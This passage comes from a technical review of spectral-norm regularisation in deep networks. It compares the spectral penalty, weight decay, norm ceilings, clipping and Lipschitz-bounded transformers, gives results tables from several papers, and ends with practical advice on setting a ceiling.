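This projection still shrinks the small singular values along with the large ones. With c = 1, it turns 4, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 0.25 and 0.13, whereas clipping only the values above 1 gives 1, 1 and 0.5. In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) object that rescaling is not a true projection and may replace a layer with one that behaves very differently. Gouk and colleagues describe the rescaled matrix as the closest permitted matrix, which is correct if we measure distance by the spectral norm, because rescaling and clipping then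 move the matrix equally far. The distances can differ in the Frobenius norm. For a matrix with one singular value of 4 and 99 of 1, clipping at 1 moves it by 3 and rescaling by 8.04.

Clipping is harder for convolutions because a small kernel cannot produce every set of singular values. A 1 × 1 convolution with one channel multiplies every pixel by the same number, so all its singular values are equal and no method can lower just one of them.

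### The spectral penalty against weight decay

Yoshida and Miyato compared their penalty with weight decay, with adversarial training (which adds images altered to raise the loss) and with no regularisation. They trained VGGNet on CIFAR-10, a Network-in-Network model (NIN) on CIFAR-100, and DenseNets on CIFAR-100 and on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. They ran each combination with batches of 64 and of 4,096 images, because large batches speed up parallel training but usually produce networks that generalise worse. They chose λ by grid search, which gave 0.0001 for weight decay and 0.01 for the spectral penalty in every setting.

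They defined the generalisation gap as the smallest difference between training and test accuracy over all points where test accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold. Each cell gives the test accuracy, then this gap.

| Network, data | Batch | None | Weight decay | Adversarial | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 0.898 / 0.079 | 0.897 / 0.074 | 0.884 / 0.109 | 0.904 / 0.068 |
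| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 0.858 / 0.092 | 0.863 / 0.064 | 0.870 / 0.064 | 0.885 / 0.045 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.626 / 0.231 | 0.672 / 0.120 | 0.627 / 0.253 | 0.669 / 0.090 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 0.597 / 0.205 | 0.618 / 0.119 | 0.607 / 0.196 | 0.640 / 0.090 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.675 / 0.317 | 0.718 / 0.080 | 0.675 / 0.299 | 0.709 / 0.095 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 0.639 / 0.235 | 0.671 / 0.111 | 0.649 / 0.110 | 0.697 / 0.051 |
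| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 0.724 / 0.063 | 0.723 / 0.073 | 0.707 / 0.069 | 0.735 / 0.068 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 0.686 / 0.096 | 0.689 / 0.057 | 0.676 / 0.015 | 0.697 / 0.042 |

With large batches, the spectral penalty had the best accuracy in all four pairs, beating weight decay by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With small batches, the two methods were about level, and each won two pairs. Yoshida and Miyato write that the penalty had the smallest generalisation gap everywhere except on STL-10, but weight decay also had a smaller gap for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 at batch 64. Each result comes from a single seed, so differences of less than a point may be noise.

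Part of the spectral penalty's advantage at large batches may come from the choice of hyperparameters. The learning rate was ten times higher with batches of 4,096, but an epoch has 64 times fewer steps, so the total decay ηλT over the same number of epochs was 6.4 times smaller for both methods. However, the spectral penalty's λ was a hundred times larger than weight decay's. At a learning rate of 0.1, the spectral penalty removes 0.1% of the top singular value per step, whereas weight decay removes 0.001% of every singular value. Tuning λ separately for each batch size would make the comparison fairer.

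The singular values changed as the linear model predicts. In a weight matrix from the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the spectrum was highly skewed without regularisation. Weight decay and adversarial training shrank the spectrum but kept its shape, while the spectral penalty made it flat. Yoshida and Miyato think the flat spectrum is why the penalty works better, since weight decay shrinks all directions and may discard information about the input.

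The networks trained with the spectral penalty generalised best, but they also had the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness that is usually expected to be lower in networks that generalise well. Yoshida and Miyato suggest that the same shift in the weights has a larger effect when the weights are small, and conclude that this eigenvalue is a poor predictor of generalisation. Jiang and colleagues' best sharpness measure scales the shift by the size of each weight, so the two findings do not conflict.

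They also measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. On test images its length rose during training along with the generalisation gap, but on training images it fell. Their main argument for penalising the weights is that this limits sensitivity at every input, including inputs not seen in training.

### Ceilings on image classifiers

Gouk and colleagues' results are less favourable to the spectral penalty. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with the ceiling applied to spectral norms.

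| Network, data | None | Spectral penalty | Dropout | Ceiling | Batch norm | Batch norm and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 88.39 | 87.30 | 89.55 | 88.98 | 90.45 | 93.25 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 56.14 | 56.21 | 53.50 | 57.51 | 64.17 | 70.19 |
| VGG-style, SVHN | 96.95 | 96.41 | 97.77 | 96.59 | 96.90 | 98.03 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 91.49 | 91.58 | 91.61 | 91.64 | 91.30 | 92.36 |

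The spectral ceiling alone changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.4 points. Adding it to batch normalisation raised accuracy by 1.1 to 6.0 points. Wide residual networks, which always used batch normalisation, gained 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, and lost 0.04 on SVHN. With the spectral penalty, the SVHN residual network failed to train and reached only 9.09% accuracy. On ten tabular datasets, where Gouk and colleagues repeated their runs, the ceiling alone made no statistically significant difference.

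They chose c on validation data. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose and then fell as c increased, and the network underfitted at c = 2. The final network used c = 4, but some layers ended with norms slightly above 4 because training estimated each norm with a single power iteration, which can only underestimate it. Even if every layer had a norm of at most 4, the Lipschitz bound for 19 layers would be 4¹⁹, about 270 billion.

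In a small regression problem, the target was sin(x) + 0.2·cos(19x), a slow wave with a small fast ripple. For a certain range of limits c on the largest singular value, the network learned the wave but not the ripple. At c = 1 it could not fit even the wave, although sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Gouk and colleagues attribute this failure to optimisation.

Experiments with clipping show the same rise and fall. Sedghi and colleagues clipped the convolutions of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 every 100 steps. Without clipping, the layers had norms between 2.5 and 2.8 and the test error was 6.2%. Ceilings of 1 and 0.5 lowered the error to 5.5% and 5.3%, a ceiling of 0.1 raised it to 6.7%, and ceilings of 2.5 and 3 made little difference. Singla and Feizi found that the same clipping method improved accuracy by 1.05 points without weight decay and 0.77 points with it, so the benefits of the two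 regularisers overlap only partly.

*Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* compared clipping with Gouk and colleagues' rescaling on VGG-19, with a ceiling of 0.5, and found that clipping did better in almost all cases. The benefits were smaller in a wide residual network, perhaps because its convolutions only add corrections to the signal that the skip connections carry.

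### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so limiting the weights of a standard transformer does not give the network one. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the architecture as well. They removed layer normalisation, divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d, and replaced each residual connection x + F(x) with a weighted average of x and F(x). They then limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They rescaled the spectral norm for the shape of each matrix, so that a norm of 1 means a spectral norm of √(outputs/inputs).

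They compared seven ways of limiting a matrix, including weight decay, rescaling and a method that resets only the largest singular value. One of their new methods, the "soft cap", limits all the singular values at once without computing any of them. It relies on WWᵀW having the same singular vectors as W but cubed singular values. The method replaces W by W − αWWᵀW, then applies the same step to the result with a plus sign. For α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.37, a value of 1 becomes 0.97, and a value of 0.1 is almost unchanged. With the Muon optimiser, no update can raise the norm by more than the learning rate, so they can calculate the α that keeps the norm below a chosen ceiling.

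In a small network on CIFAR-10, only rescaling and two capping methods came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with weight decay. Resetting the largest singular value did not enforce the limit, because several singular values can grow in one step.

Limiting the largest singular value does little harm to the performance of small models. A transformer with 2 million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. The baseline was larger but used a different optimiser, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that it may not have been carefully tuned.

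The drawback was large for a network with 145 million weights trained on text from the internet. The ceiling on the largest singular value applies to each weight matrix, while the bound applies to the whole network.

| Model | Ceiling | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 39.4% |
| Rescaling | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% |
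| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 | 34.8% |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5% |
| Rescaling | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 | 36.2% |
| Rescaling | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5% |

The network with a bound of 10 lost 18 points of accuracy. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as many tokens. The bounds multiply from block to block, and a single feedforward block whose two matrices both have norm 16 can magnify a difference between inputs 256 times.

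The real network stayed far from this worst case. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The limits also kept training stable, since the same architecture diverged without them. Stability is therefore the ceiling's benefit here, and the bound is too large to explain generalisation. Newhouse and colleagues found no principle for choosing the ceiling and relied on sweeps.

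### Muon in adversarial training

Muon with decoupled weight decay keeps every spectral norm below 1/λ, so Yan and colleagues asked whether it makes networks more robust in adversarial training. They trained each network against two types of altered image and tested it against three. The table gives the percentage of images that the best saved version of each network classified correctly under all three attacks.

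| Network, data | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.37 | 36.53 | 39.27 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 37.74 | 37.15 | 37.89 |
| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 36.51 | 34.65 | 39.15 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 29.62 | 12.02 | 27.03 |
| ViT-L, CIFAR-10 | 32.50 | 11.23 | 28.18 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.17 | 2.49 | 16.21 |

Muon beat AdamW in every comparison, but it beat SGD only on the two wide residual networks. The WideResNet-34-20 trained with Muon had fallen to 11.10% by the end of training, so the result depends on saving the network at the right time.

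These differences are poor evidence about the spectral norm, because the ceiling of 2,000 was far above the norms of ordinary layers. The form of Muon's updates is a more likely explanation.

### Encouraging a large singular value

In *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested several regularisers that favour a large spectral norm, which should harm generalisation if a small one were the reason networks generalise well. They started from Martin and Mahoney's finding that well-trained networks have weight spectra with heavy tails, meaning a few very large singular values.

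One of them penalises the stable rank r of each fully connected layer. The gradient of r is

(2/σ²) · (W − r·σuvᵀ)

In the top direction this equals 2(1 − r)/σ, which is negative when r is above 1. Gradient descent therefore raises the largest singular value and lowers the others, whereas the spectral penalty lowers the largest. Another regulariser adds a term that falls as the largest singular value grows. The term comes from giving this value a prior in the form of a Fréchet distribution, which describes the maxima of heavy-tailed data.

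| Method | Dense network, KMNIST | Dense network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.19 | 54.97 | 92.65 |
| Weight decay | 89.44 | 55.56 | 93.15 |
| Spectral penalty | 89.27 | 55.27 | 92.78 |
| Stable-rank penalty | 89.48 | 55.82 | 93.19 |
| Fréchet term | 89.64 | 55.45 | 93.07 |

Both regularisers improved on no regularisation, but they beat weight decay only slightly. On ResNet-18 the stable-rank penalty beat weight decay by 0.04 points, less than the standard error of either figure. Its clearest lead was 0.26 points, for the dense network on CIFAR-10. The comparison also disadvantages the spectral penalty, because Xiao and colleagues used a strength of 0.0001, a hundred times weaker than Yoshida and Miyato's.

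The spectral penalty raises the stable rank and the stable-rank penalty lowers it, but both can improve accuracy. The stable rank does not depend on the overall scale of the matrix, so penalising it does not limit the product of spectral norms.

### What these experiments prove about cause

Every method in this section changes how the network trains as well as the norm it ends with. Spectral normalisation is the best-studied case. In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) prove that it prevents gradients from exploding and vanishing. They compare it to a well-known rule for setting the scale of the initial weights, but spectral normalisation maintains this scale throughout training. The popular version normalises the reshaped kernel, so it does not enforce the Lipschitz limit exactly. They observe that it nevertheless works without tuning, while stricter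 versions perform poorly untuned, which suggests that a low Lipschitz constant is not the whole benefit.

Gouk and colleagues' large gains with batch normalisation are similarly ambiguous. Capping the weights of a normalised layer mainly changes its effective learning rate, but their method also caps the normalisation's trained scales, which does restrict the function. The published results do not show how much each effect contributed to the gains.

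Lower norms also do not reliably improve accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small networks to the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound was more robust to altered images. This is good evidence that the bound matters for robustness, which theory links to it directly, but weak evidence that it matters for generalisation.

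A convincing experiment would tune the learning rate separately for each method, compare networks at the same training loss, and record the product of norms divided by the margin. It would also include a control that changes the scale of the weights without limiting the function, as Bjorck and colleagues did for weight decay. Neither Yoshida and Miyato nor Gouk and colleagues did any of this, so their results show that the methods can help, but not that they help because the norm is smaller.

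### Choosing a method and its strength

Tuned weight decay is the baseline for comparing test accuracy. The spectral penalty is most worth trying with very large batches. The penalty needs a much larger strength than weight decay because it acts on only one direction. A reasonable grid runs from 0.001 to 0.1, centred on 0.01.

A ceiling is easier to set from measurements than from theory:

1. Train the network without a ceiling and record the converged norm of every layer, with batch normalisation folded in.
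2. Try ceilings of about 100%, 50%, 30% and 15% of the typical norm. Sedghi and colleagues' best results came at roughly 20% to 40%, and at 4% the error was higher than with no ceiling.
3. Retune the learning rate at each ceiling, and choose on validation data with several seeds.
4. Prefer clipping to rescaling if the extra computation is affordable, since clipping leaves the smaller singular values alone.

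Guaranteeing a Lipschitz bound of B on a plain network with L layers requires a ceiling of B^(1/L) on each layer's spectral norm. A bound of 100 over 19 layers limits each norm to 1.27, so a useful guarantee usually reduces accuracy. After training, the bound should be calculated from each layer's measured norm, found by running power iteration to convergence, instead of from the ceiling.

Spectral normalisation is a good default for the discriminator of an image generator and needs no strength setting. It fixes the spectral norm of each layer, so the margins and stable ranks are more useful to report than the product of the spectral norms.
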